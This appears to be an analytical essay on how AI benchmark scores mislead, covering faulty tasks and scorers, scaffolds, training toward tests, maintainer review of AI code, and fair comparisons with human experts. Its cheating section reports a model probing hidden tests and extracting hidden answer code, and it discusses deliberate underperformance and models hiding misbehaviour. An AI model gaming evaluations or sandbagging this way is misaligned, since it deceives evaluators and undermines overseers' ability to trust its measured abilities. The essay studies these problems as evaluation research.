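The best model's score on SWE-bench Pro shows that models also pass broken tasks. If 30% of the 731 tasks are broken, about 512 are sound. The best model passed 80.3%, or about 587, so at least 75 of its passes were on broken tasks. On those, it may have done incomplete work that a lenient test accepted, guessed an unstated requirement, or remembered the original code. OpenAI reports that leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. With this many broken tasks, it is hard to know how much of the last part of that rise was real improvement.

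Strict and lenient scoring don't simply cancel out. Suppose a scorer wrongly rejects 5% of good work and wrongly accepts 5% of bad work. A model that really succeeds 98% of the time will then get a score of

0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 93.2%

A faulty scorer can give a score of 23% to a model that really succeeds 20% of the time. The same scorer can make a strong model look worse than it is, because a strong model produces hardly any bad work that could pass by mistake. On short tasks, where leading models pass nearly everything, faulty scorers will therefore mostly underestimate ability. These models fail 2 to 4% of the four-minute tasks in METR's suite, and some of those failures may be due to faults in the tasks.

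METR has found such faults in its own scoring. When it compared scaffolds, some correct answers were marked wrong because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and METR rescored them after reading the attempts. A program that checks for an exact text match will reject such an answer, even though a person would hardly notice the difference.

FrontierMath had a similar problem with its answers. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human checks, it put the share with errors at 42%. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Among the 50 hardest problems, known as Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed seven. If all 19 had a wrong official answer, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored 62%.

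Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that all the models scored higher on the corrected set, but their ranking stayed much the same, as expected if the errors had lowered their scores by similar amounts. A faulty benchmark can therefore still show which of two models is better. It is much less useful for deciding whether either has reached human level, because that depends on the score itself.

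AI is making such audits cheaper, but a model that helps decide which problems are faulty may be biased towards flagging those it can't solve. Removing valid problems would inflate the model's score. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers marked more tasks as broken than the agents did, which suggests that the agents didn't show this bias there.

### Cheating

Lenient scorers also make cheating possible, and cheating raises the score if it goes undetected. The effect of detected cheating depends on how testers count it, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

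METR (2026) tested the model on the TH1.1 suite in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in the same simple scaffold. In some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol used its early submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
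|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR's standard rule counts these attempts as failures. This gives companies no credit for a model that cheats, and it is the right rule for anyone who needs work done as instructed. But it measures ability accurately only if the model would have failed all of those tasks when working honestly. It will underestimate the ability of a model that takes shortcuts on tasks it could have done properly.

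Counting runs in which the model cheated as successes assumes that it could have done all of those tasks honestly. This is very generous, since cheating helps a model most on tasks it can't do.

A tester who leaves out the attempts in which a model cheated assumes that, without cheating, it would have succeeded as often in those attempts as in the others. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds honestly in four, fails honestly in two and cheats in four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% if the tester leaves those attempts out. If the model cheated only when it was stuck, 40% is correct and 67% is much too high.

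Excluding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for measuring a strong model. The upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, because so few failures remained on long tasks that the success curve could extend almost without limit.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-run trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had provided. That conclusion is reasonable, and the 11.3-hour figure fits it best. But because METR used the trend to interpret this measurement, the measurement is not independent evidence for the trend.

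To find cheating, METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious attempts among the roughly 1,000 that an evaluation produces, and staff flag others by hand. Several people review each flagged attempt before METR decides its score. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also gave METR the model's raw written reasoning, which can show what the model was trying to do when its actions are ambiguous.

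METR thinks the rate of cheating also depends on the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the task, so the same model might cheat less if the instructions were clearer. A tester can learn more by fixing the loophole and rerunning the task than by debating how to score the first attempt, because the new run shows directly whether the model can do the task without cheating.

Any count of cheating leaves out the cases reviewers miss. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the test environment and seemed well aware of its situation. METR worries that if later models show less bad behaviour, they may have learned to hide it. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's report before publication, although METR states that this changed none of its conclusions.

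A model might also do badly on purpose, which would make it look less able than it is. METR's review of its work last winter reports that automated monitoring has improved for both cheating and deliberate underperformance. Deliberate underperformance is harder to confirm than cheating, because a model that pretends it can't do a task can look just like one that really can't.

### Scaffold and effort

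A poor scaffold can hide a great deal of ability. The clearest case is GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores with two scaffolds and several settings for how much the model reasons. These are some of the results, with the approximate cost of each run:

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Scaffold with OpenAI's own context handling |
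|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

Changing the scaffold affected Astra's score far more than changing the reasoning effort. With OpenAI's context handling and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did at maximum effort in the standard scaffold. The cheapest run in each column was the one at maximum effort.

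The scaffolds differ in what the model can remember. OpenAI had studied this in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. It found that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from only its past moves and some brief notes. When the record grew too long, the scaffold also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

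ARC Prize defends its standard scaffold because it treats every company's models the same way, which makes their scores comparable. ARC Prize also believes that a true AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, by deciding for itself what to write down. The other scaffold keeps the model's private reasoning, but ARC Prize can't see it, so outsiders can't check how the model reached its moves.

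When models are compared with people, a scaffold that erases the model's reasoning puts the model at a disadvantage, because a person playing one of these games remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. With OpenAI's context handling and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median number of actions among members of the public who completed the level, so it leaves out people who failed.

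On this evidence, Astra learns these games more efficiently than a typical person. Even its 62.7% in the standard scaffold may be at or above the typical human score. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, although Astra's score comes from a different, partly private set.

Comparing scores from different scaffolds can be badly misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the scaffold with OpenAI's context handling, while GPT-5.6 Sol's came from the standard one. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold, still about eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

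For time horizons, the scaffold seems to matter much less. Critics had suggested that METR's simple scaffolds made models look weaker than they would in commercial products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR (2026) tested this in February. Its simplest scaffold, ReAct, lets the model take an action, see the result and repeat. A second one, Triframe, has the model propose several actions, rate them and carry out the best.

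Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and ReAct. When METR repeatedly resampled the tasks, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples. GPT-5 did slightly worse in Codex than in Triframe, with Codex ahead in 14.5% of the samples, but that difference could be due to chance. To test whether Claude Code would do better with a higher limit on the text the model could process, METR raised the limit from 8 million tokens to 32 million, and the horizon barely changed.

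The commercial scaffolds are designed for use with a user present. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its work by offering to do more, although nobody was there to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its list of steps to the end, noticed that the result was poor and submitted it anyway. METR's scaffolds suit tests where the agent works alone, and the comparison might have come out differently if a user had been checking in.

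The best explanation for the difference between METR's results and ARC Prize's is probably that extra planning and file-editing tools add little, while losing the model's reasoning between moves lowers performance a lot. METR's finding also covers only two models. When METR moved its old tasks to new evaluation software, the horizons of two models fell significantly, GPT-4o's from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78 minutes, while three other models showed no clear change. In a later test with the new suite, the old and new software gave almost the same horizons.

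The right scaffold depends on the question. To find out which of two models is better, researchers should run both in the same scaffold. To find out whether AI can do a task as well as a person, they should use the best scaffold available, because a failure in a poor one doesn't show that AI can't do the task. But the scaffold shouldn't do the task for the model. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a scaffold that let it write programs to search for solutions. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

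METR's practice lies between the two approaches. It tries several scaffolds for each model on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the best one on the main suite. Keeping the two sets of tasks separate prevents METR from tuning the scaffold to the test. Chen and colleagues say that measuring how much of an agent's ability comes from the model and how much from the scaffold is one of the field's main unsolved measurement problems.

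### Training towards the test

A company can raise a model's horizon without contamination or cheating by training the model on the kinds of task in the suite. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, points out that this would be easy. The longest horizon rose from about one hour to more than four during 2025, but METR's original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. Most of them come from HCAST, and a public paper describes the topics its tasks cover. Many involve cybersecurity contests or machine learning, so a company could buy or generate similar exercises for training.

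A few topics can greatly affect a model's estimated horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long but on none of the six between two and four hours, so its estimated horizon was just under an hour. Most of those six tasks were cybersecurity contests, and the post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model for hacking because of the dangers. If so, a safety decision lowered the model's horizon, which people read as a measure of general ability.

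Solving a few more tasks can also greatly lengthen a model's horizon. A commenter on the post gives overall success rates of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5's horizon on that suite was about twice GPT-5's and three times o3's. The five-point gap between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 is eight or nine tasks on a suite of 170.

The post argues that METR measures exactly the skills that companies are working hardest on, programming and machine learning, so the trend probably won't hold for other work. It doesn't claim that companies are training for METR's chart. They have good commercial reasons to improve at those skills anyway.

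The post also argued that METR's choice of a logistic curve made an exponential trend almost inevitable. A METR employee replied that many other curves produce the same trend. The trend arises because the tasks are spread fairly evenly across a logarithmic scale of length and the models' success rates have risen steadily. Another commenter added that solving one more task keeps a model on the trend only if the model is released at the right time. The post's author largely accepted the point about the curve, but still considered the overlap between METR's topics and companies' priorities a serious problem.

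METR accepts part of this. One of the paper's authors agreed in the comments that the small number and narrow range of tasks were among its main limitations. In a January note, METR went further, saying that companies can turn anything a program can grade into a training exercise. To avoid any overestimate of real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic exercises than the companies do, which is hard.

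When METR added 73 tasks to the original suite in the move to TH1.1, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. If companies had trained the models to pass the particular tasks in the original suite, the horizons should have fallen. This is some evidence against very narrow training, but not against training for the general type of work, since the new tasks also came from HCAST.

Unlike contamination or cheating, this kind of training gives a model real ability. A company that needs the type of programming in METR's suite will get the performance the score indicates. But the model may not have improved as much at work nobody trained it for. Such uneven improvement may be particularly likely with short tasks, because it is easy to produce thousands of them and check the answers automatically.

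### The checks and their limits

| Error | Effect on the score | Main check | What the check cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Raises it | Use private, new or altered tasks, and question the model about known solutions | Leaks of private tasks, and memory of similar problems |
| Scorer too strict | Lowers it, most for strong models | Have experts review tasks that good models keep failing | Faults that the reviewers also miss |
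| Scorer too lenient | Raises it, most for weak models | Read a sample of the work that passed | Bad work outside the sample |
| Cheating | Raises it if undetected; otherwise depends on the counting rule | Search and read the attempts, repair the loophole and run the task again | Cheating that the model hides well |
| Deliberate underperformance | Lowers it | Monitor the model's actions and reasoning | A convincing pretence of inability |
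| Poor scaffold or too little effort | Lowers it | Try several scaffolds and larger budgets on separate practice tasks | A better scaffold that nobody has tried |
| Training towards the test | Raises it more than ability at other work | Test on topics that companies have not trained for | Training that companies have not disclosed |

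## Does success on test tasks carry over to real work of the same length?

The leading models of early 2026 pass roughly 90 to 94% of METR's tasks that take a person 15 minutes. Ordinary 15-minute jobs are often less tidy than these tasks, which may make them harder for a model, and the person who receives the work usually has requirements that a program can't check.

### What the test tasks leave out

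A program scores every task in METR's original suite, so the suite leaves out much open-ended work. The tasks also involve no other people or agents, so a model never has to wait for a colleague's answer or guess what a rival will do. Few tasks limit resources such as money or the number of questions an agent may ask. The environment usually changes only when the agent acts, whereas in an office job a customer may change an order halfway through the work.

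An agent in METR's suite can also usually undo a mistake and try again, whereas one blunder in chess can lose a game that was going well. Kwa and colleagues included few unforgiving tasks partly to save money on human baselines, since people fail such tasks more often and METR has to pay them even when they fail.

Lee points out that in real workplaces, people may not know what needs doing, goals can change along the way, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether someone did the job well. Some of these complications are less common in short tasks. For example, a customer is unlikely to change an order during a five-minute job. But even a task that takes seconds can involve a mistake nobody can undo, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person.

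### How much does messiness matter?

Kwa and colleagues call work with such complications "messy". To measure its effect, they listed 16 yes-or-no features that they expected to make real work harder for AI. One was whether the task uses up something the agent can't easily replace, such as a limited number of guesses. Another was whether a fairly weak but qualified person would have more than a 20% chance of making a permanent mistake in the first half of the job. Two contractors and a researcher labelled the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for these features, and each task's messiness score was the number it had.

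The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

They then compared the success rate on each task with the rate predicted from its length. For each extra point of messiness, the success rate was about 8 percentage points lower relative to that prediction. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain.

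That average comes from models that failed many of the tasks, so it may not apply to current models on short ones. It may be more realistic to assume that each complication reduces the odds of success by a fixed proportion. A fall from 50% to 42% reduces the odds by a little over a quarter. If the same reduction applies to a model that passes 97% of tidy four-minute tasks, one extra complication lowers its success rate to 96%. Five lower it to about 87%, so the model could fail about one in eight ordinary jobs of the same length.

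METR's data can't confirm this, because messier tasks tended to be longer and the suite had very few short, messy ones. The choice of features probably also exaggerates the effect, because Kwa and colleagues picked ones they expected to trouble the models available at the time, and later models may have overcome some of them.

Models improved on messier tasks about as fast as on tidier ones. Among tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. This is good evidence that a few complications don't stop progress, but even the messier tasks were tidy compared with most jobs.

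Kwa and colleagues describe some failures that show how messiness can affect a small step. In one task, agents had to use an unfamiliar programming interface. They knew where to find its documentation, but they typically guessed the commands and read the documentation only after getting an error. In another task, they had to open a file without knowing how its text was encoded. Even the best models tried one encoding after another, and none ran the standard command that identifies the right one. Guessing delayed these agents only a little, but an employee who guesses at commands in a company's live customer database can do real damage.

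### Would the maintainers accept the work?

Kwa and colleagues also had people judge whether the work was good enough. For the real jobs from METR's own code, maintainers graded each attempt as they would a colleague's work. They gave 1 for work they would accept unchanged, 0.75 for acceptable work with small flaws, 0.25 for work that needed minor changes before they would accept it, and 0 for work that needed a fundamental rewrite.

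Three of the jobs took a maintainer about five minutes. OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.875 on one and 0.85 on another, but scored zero on the third, which was to write comments across ten files. The other three jobs took maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, and none of the three models ever scored above zero on them.

The maintainers took three and a half minutes on average to mark an attempt. Easier jobs took less time to mark, but if a job takes five minutes to do, even two minutes of checking uses up much of the time saved. The checking also required someone who knew the code. Maintainers' marks had correlations of about 0.9 with one another, while outside contractors' marks had correlations of only 0.5 to 0.6.

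METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) tested this on a much larger scale. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program, and merging it makes it part of the official version. The study used SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software faults. AI companies regularly cite their scores on it to show progress, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

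Four maintainers of three open-source programs reviewed 296 AI-written repairs covering 95 problems, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each repair. Five models wrote the AI repairs, the oldest an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the problems were small, and the original human repairs changed about 17 lines of code on average.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs, all of which their projects had accepted, and said they would accept only 68% of them. They were therefore somewhat stricter or less predictable than the original reviewers, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. A model whose repairs they accepted 34% of the time would get 50%.

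Even with this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their scores on the automatic tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR's counts imply that the models passed the tests on about 56% of the problems, and that the maintainers would have accepted about 37% of the repairs that passed, compared with 68% of the human repairs.

The maintainers rejected some repairs because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and others because they broke a different part of the program or failed to fix the original fault. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more acceptable repairs than its predecessor, but also more that passed the tests without properly solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more acceptable repairs than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its remaining failures involved only code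 quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

Maintainers' fussiness about details doesn't explain most of the gap between their judgments and the automatic test results. METR also counted a repair as successful if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human repairs met that standard, but the models' scores were still only about half their scores on the automatic tests.

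The conditions were unequal, though. Each model had one attempt and got no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human repairs. However, METR helped the models by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which a project would normally require. METR expects that better instructions and a chance to respond to feedback would solve many of the problems, and it does not claim that models are unable to meet the maintainers' standards.

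The automatic tests can also reject good work, as OpenAI's audit showed, but this was rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed repairs that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and found valid work on only one of those problems.

METR's results also give some sign that the gap is growing. The models' acceptance rates rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than their test scores. But the difference is small and uncertain when METR counts only models that led the field at release, and it reverses for one of the three programs.

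METR's earlier comparison, from 2025, is less useful than the 2026 study as evidence about short tasks. The original human changes averaged more than 500 lines, and the comparison covered 18 tasks and one model. It used METR's own reviewers instead of outside maintainers.

Another METR study found, to its researchers' surprise, that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI tools in early 2025, even though the best models could already solve 40 to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The 2026 study may partly explain this, since a repair that passes the tests can still leave a developer with a lot of work.

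### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures on the real jobs its own researchers give to AI agents, including any mess those jobs involve. An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI groups the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need. The analysis in its September report covered only tasks whose outcome could be established.

The November update, which OpenAI describes as measuring what agents complete on their own, gives success rates for two ranges of length. METR's formula can turn these into rough time horizons:

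| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The horizons in the last two rows are calculated from the published percentages and are not OpenAI's own figures. The calculation uses a single length for all tasks in a range, about 2.8 or 5.7 hours. The 80% horizons are especially uncertain because they are far shorter than the tasks the percentages cover.

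Rates for other kinds of work fell between those for monitoring a model's training and writing code to run finished models. The Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and test models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

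According to the September report, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. METR's agents get no such help, so counting these tasks as successes would make OpenAI's agents look more independent than they were. But human employees also ask questions and get corrections during a day's work, so needing help once doesn't by itself show that an agent is below human level.

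OpenAI's researchers value the agents despite these failures. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that in an internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. An agent that fails half the time can still be very useful if it is fast and a researcher can run several at once, even though the researcher can't trust each piece of its work.

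### Naam's 16-minute horizon

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam bases his criticism of benchmark horizons partly on these figures. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal tasks and nine minutes for Google's, which Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward to allow for tasks that may have been ambiguous or impossible and failures that may have come from faulty tools.

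OpenAI's published percentages support a figure of about this size. The calculation above also gives 16 minutes for October, but the exact match is partly luck because that calculation includes no such adjustment. At that level, agents fail about one in five 15-minute tasks, roughly two to four times the failure rate of leading models on METR's tasks of that length.

Naam compares the 16 minutes with an estimate of the time horizon METR would measure, based on scores on Epoch AI's capability index. He finds a 33-fold gap, which implies an estimate of about nine hours, but nobody measured that figure. If we use the four hours that METR reported for Claude Mythos Preview instead, the gap is 15-fold.

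Familiarity with the code could explain much of the remaining gap, since METR's baseliners took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of its code. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who knows the project, a task estimated at 16 minutes could take a baseliner between 80 minutes and nearly five hours. That range includes METR's four hours, so the two results might be consistent.

Naam recognises this difference but puts it at no more than about tenfold, which would leave part of the gap unexplained. It is hard to say who is right, because OpenAI gives its task lengths as the estimated time a human would take but doesn't specify how well that person knows the project, and METR's comparison covered only four jobs.

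The two sets of tasks were also chosen differently. METR's agents attempt every task in a fixed suite, while OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to hand over. The researchers may avoid tasks they expect an agent to fail, which would raise the agents' success rate. They may also keep easy jobs for themselves because explaining them takes longer than doing them. Leaving out tasks with an uncertain outcome could push the success rate either way.

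Naam also claims that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. The calculation from the published percentages also shows slow growth over a longer period, from 13 minutes in March to 16 minutes in October. But the implied 50% horizon grew more than two and a half times over the same seven months. It doubled about every five months, which is not much slower than on METR's tasks.

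Naam's conclusion that the 80% horizon grew slowly depends on how steeply success fell with task length in each month. The March figures suggest a steeper fall than the October ones. If the slope was the same in both months, the 80% horizon would have risen fourfold, from about 7 to 28 minutes. Naam had more than two percentages per month to work from, because he used OpenAI's charts, which show more ranges of length than its text. Even so, his conclusion about growth is less certain than his conclusion that the 80% horizon is short.

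Infobae reports that OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March may reflect changes in what researchers delegate. Those changes could also hide improvement. According to OpenAI's September report, researchers increasingly hand over higher-level work, so a three-hour task in October may have been harder than a three-hour task in March.

Naam is right that a four-hour horizon on METR's suite doesn't mean a model can reliably do four hours of a researcher's usual work. His figures and METR's could both be accurate for the tasks and people they describe. For an experienced employee, though, OpenAI's figures are probably the better guide. On a job that would take that person 15 minutes, an agent will probably fail more often than METR's results for 15-minute tasks suggest.

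### Short tasks in other occupations

Most short jobs are not in software or AI research. In *Rising Tides* (Mertens and colleagues, April 2026), workers evaluated model output on thousands of tasks from across the labour market. The study found only a weak link between how long a task takes a human and AI success on it.

METR found a much stronger link between task length and success in its own suite. A weak link weakens the claim that models have mastered short tasks, because good results on long tasks are then little evidence of success on short ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model does acceptable work on 60% of four-hour tasks. If its success rate fell with task length as steeply as Claude Opus 4.5's does on METR's tasks, it would succeed on about 97% of five-minute tasks. If length hardly mattered, it might succeed on only 70%.

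One likely reason for the difference is that tasks across the labour market are more varied than those in the few technical fields METR covers. In those fields, longer tasks tend to involve more steps of a similar kind. In the wider labour market, a short task may need knowledge of local rules or a particular customer, while a long one may consist of routine writing that models do well. The standard of success also differs. For example, a worker may reject a reply to a complaint because of its tone, even if the reply would take little time to write.

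METR suspects that scores on other benchmarks, such as GDPval-AA, also overstate how useful models are at work. GDPval-AA tests models on samples of professional work. METR's evidence comes from one software benchmark, so this is still a guess for other occupations.

### Messy work or stricter standards?

For short, clearly described software jobs, stricter standards seem to lower success rates more than messiness does. METR's study with maintainers found a gap of 24 percentage points from stricter standards. At 8 percentage points per complication, a task would need about three extra complications to lower success as much, and a job of a few minutes has less room for them than a long project.

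However, the two gaps overlap. Some of the repairs that maintainers rejected did not work, so a better test would have failed them too. In those cases, the automatic score overstated the models' ability, and the maintainers were not asking for anything unusual. The problem persists with newer models. TechRadar reports that work by OpenAI's agents can look finished but still contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

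Stricter standards also lower people's scores, which affects the claim that models are at human level. The maintainers rejected almost a third of the human repairs, so it would be unfair to expect models to satisfy them every time. But they rejected well over half of the AI repairs that had passed the tests. By the maintainers' standard, models are therefore further behind people than the test scores suggest, at least for models from 2024 and 2025 that had no chance to revise their work.

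For short jobs that depend on background knowledge, such as writing those comments across ten of METR's files, lower ability may matter more. Poor code quality is often easy to fix once a reviewer points it out, but a model that lacks background on the reasons for a project's conventions may need much more than one comment, and explaining them could take longer than doing the job. Nobody can say how common such jobs are, because METR's suite has so few short, messy tasks.

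## What would a fair test against human experts look like?

Suppose someone claims that a model matches experts on 10-minute tasks. Most of the work in testing this fairly is choosing the tasks, finding the experts and collecting enough results to rule out that the model is worse than the experts by an amount that matters.

### Choosing the tasks

Researchers can sample from the requests that took a software company's support desk between 5 and 20 minutes last year, because the company has a log of them. No such list exists for "10-minute tasks" in general. If researchers draw tasks from the log at random, their result applies to the whole log, which may not be true if they pick tasks that look suitable.

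Few benchmark makers work this way. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. One of their examples is the AIME, a school mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a good score doesn't predict how a model will do with larger numbers.

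One group of experts should time the tasks and a different group should compete with the model. If the same attempts serve both purposes, a task that every expert fails has no completion time and drops out, which makes the experts look more reliable than they are. Removing hard tasks has the same effect. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) suggests screening out tasks so difficult or frustrating that people stop trying. That protects the quality of the data, but it favours people if researchers do it after seeing the human results, as METR did with its shortest questions. It is safer to let reviewers remove faulty tasks before either side tries them.

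The reviewers should also check the official answers. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 117 people to 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On a test of recognising supportive language, they agreed only 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The questions were subjective, on topics such as morality and humour, and the participants were not experts, so the result doesn't carry over to programming. But a model that scores 90% on such questions may only be better than people at guessing what the benchmark's makers thought.

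### Who counts as an expert?

The word "expert" can mean someone with a relevant degree, someone who does the task every week, or one of the best people in the field. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask AI companies to state how many people took part in the human baseline, what qualified them and how the company recruited them. They cite Wei and colleagues (2025), who found that some reports claim above-average human performance without specifying which humans the AI was compared with. McCaslin and colleagues also say small samples are a frequent problem with human baselines in machine learning.

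A claim that a model matches experts at work is most naturally tested against a typical person whom an employer would pay to do the job. Comparing the model with the best result from several people on each task is much stricter. If each expert passes 80% of tasks and their failures are independent, at least one of two experts will pass 96% of tasks.

Cowley and colleagues point out that the experts should not be members of the research team. They mention one claim of better-than-human image classification that relied on a single human annotator. METR used its own staff for its shortest questions, which would be a weakness in a contest between models and people.

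Experts also need a reason to try. *ChatBench* (2025) ran one pilot that paid online workers for correct answers and one that did not. Average accuracy was slightly higher with payment in 19 of 27 comparisons. Payments should reward correct work more than speed, since METR's bonuses led some people to give up on tasks they might have finished.

### Equal conditions and blind grading

Both sides should get the same instructions, background documents and tools, except that the experts may not use AI. For example, if the experts already know a company's customers, the model should get the customer records. The researchers should set the limits before anyone starts. They might allow each expert and the model one submission, with up to 30 minutes for each expert and a fixed budget for the model. They should also decide in advance how to check for contamination and cheating.

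Small differences in how humans and models are tested can change the result. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined three companies' reports from spring 2025. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no human scores. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores, the model was ahead of experts on three of six tests and possibly level on the other three. But on one of the six, a test of solving problems in virology laboratories, the experts had to find every correct option, while the model had to find only one.

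OpenAI had also used the easier version, on which its o1 and o3 models both scored 59%. On the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version had hidden a difference between the two models, and it could also hide one between a model and an expert.

Unlike models, people also get tired. Cowley and colleagues recommend a random task order so that fatigue doesn't always affect the same tasks. They also recommend a small pilot to find confusing instructions and technical problems.

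The graders should do the same kind of work as the experts and should not know whether a person or a model produced each piece. Researchers have to remove obvious clues first, such as a model's habitual formatting. They can then ask the graders to guess the source of each piece. If the guesses are much better than chance, the grading was not really blind.

Using a model as a grader would save money, but its grading would need to be tested too. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) starts with at least three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks how much agreement falls. In the main setting, the model was an acceptable replacement in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 95 with the best prompting technique for each model. Whether a model was acceptable depended mainly on the task, and about 100 items were often enough to find out.

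### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A test with only 20 tasks can miss a large gap between a model and human experts. Suppose experts pass 19 of the tasks and the model passes 16. The difference is not significant by a standard test, because a gap at least this large would appear about a third of the time even if both were equally good. But the model failed four times as often, and the results are also compatible with a true shortfall of about 30 percentage points.

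A very large test has the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) explains that with more than eleven thousand paired trials, even an effect too small to matter will be statistically significant.

A non-inferiority test is more useful. Before the test, the researchers choose a margin, the largest shortfall in the model's pass rate that they would accept. They then test whether the true shortfall is smaller. Suppose they choose 5 percentage points and each side attempts 235 tasks. The experts pass 223 and the model passes 221, so the observed shortfall is 0.9 points. The researchers can be 95% confident that the true shortfall is below about 4.3 points, which is within the margin, so the model passes the test.

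If the model had passed only 217 tasks, the upper limit would have been 6.3 points and the model would have missed the margin. An ordinary significance test would have found no significant difference from the experts in either case. Missing the margin doesn't prove that the model is worse, and a larger test might still show that it is good enough.

An equivalence test, by contrast, requires the difference between the model's and people's performance to be small in both directions. Omar and colleagues point out that a model can fail such a test by being better than people, so it is the wrong test for deciding whether a model is good enough to use.

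### Choosing the margin

The right margin depends on how serious a failure is. If experts fail 5% of tasks, a margin of five percentage points allows a model to fail almost 10%, nearly twice the experts' rate. That may be fine for writing first drafts, but a model with that failure rate would hardly be "matching experts" at checking prescriptions.

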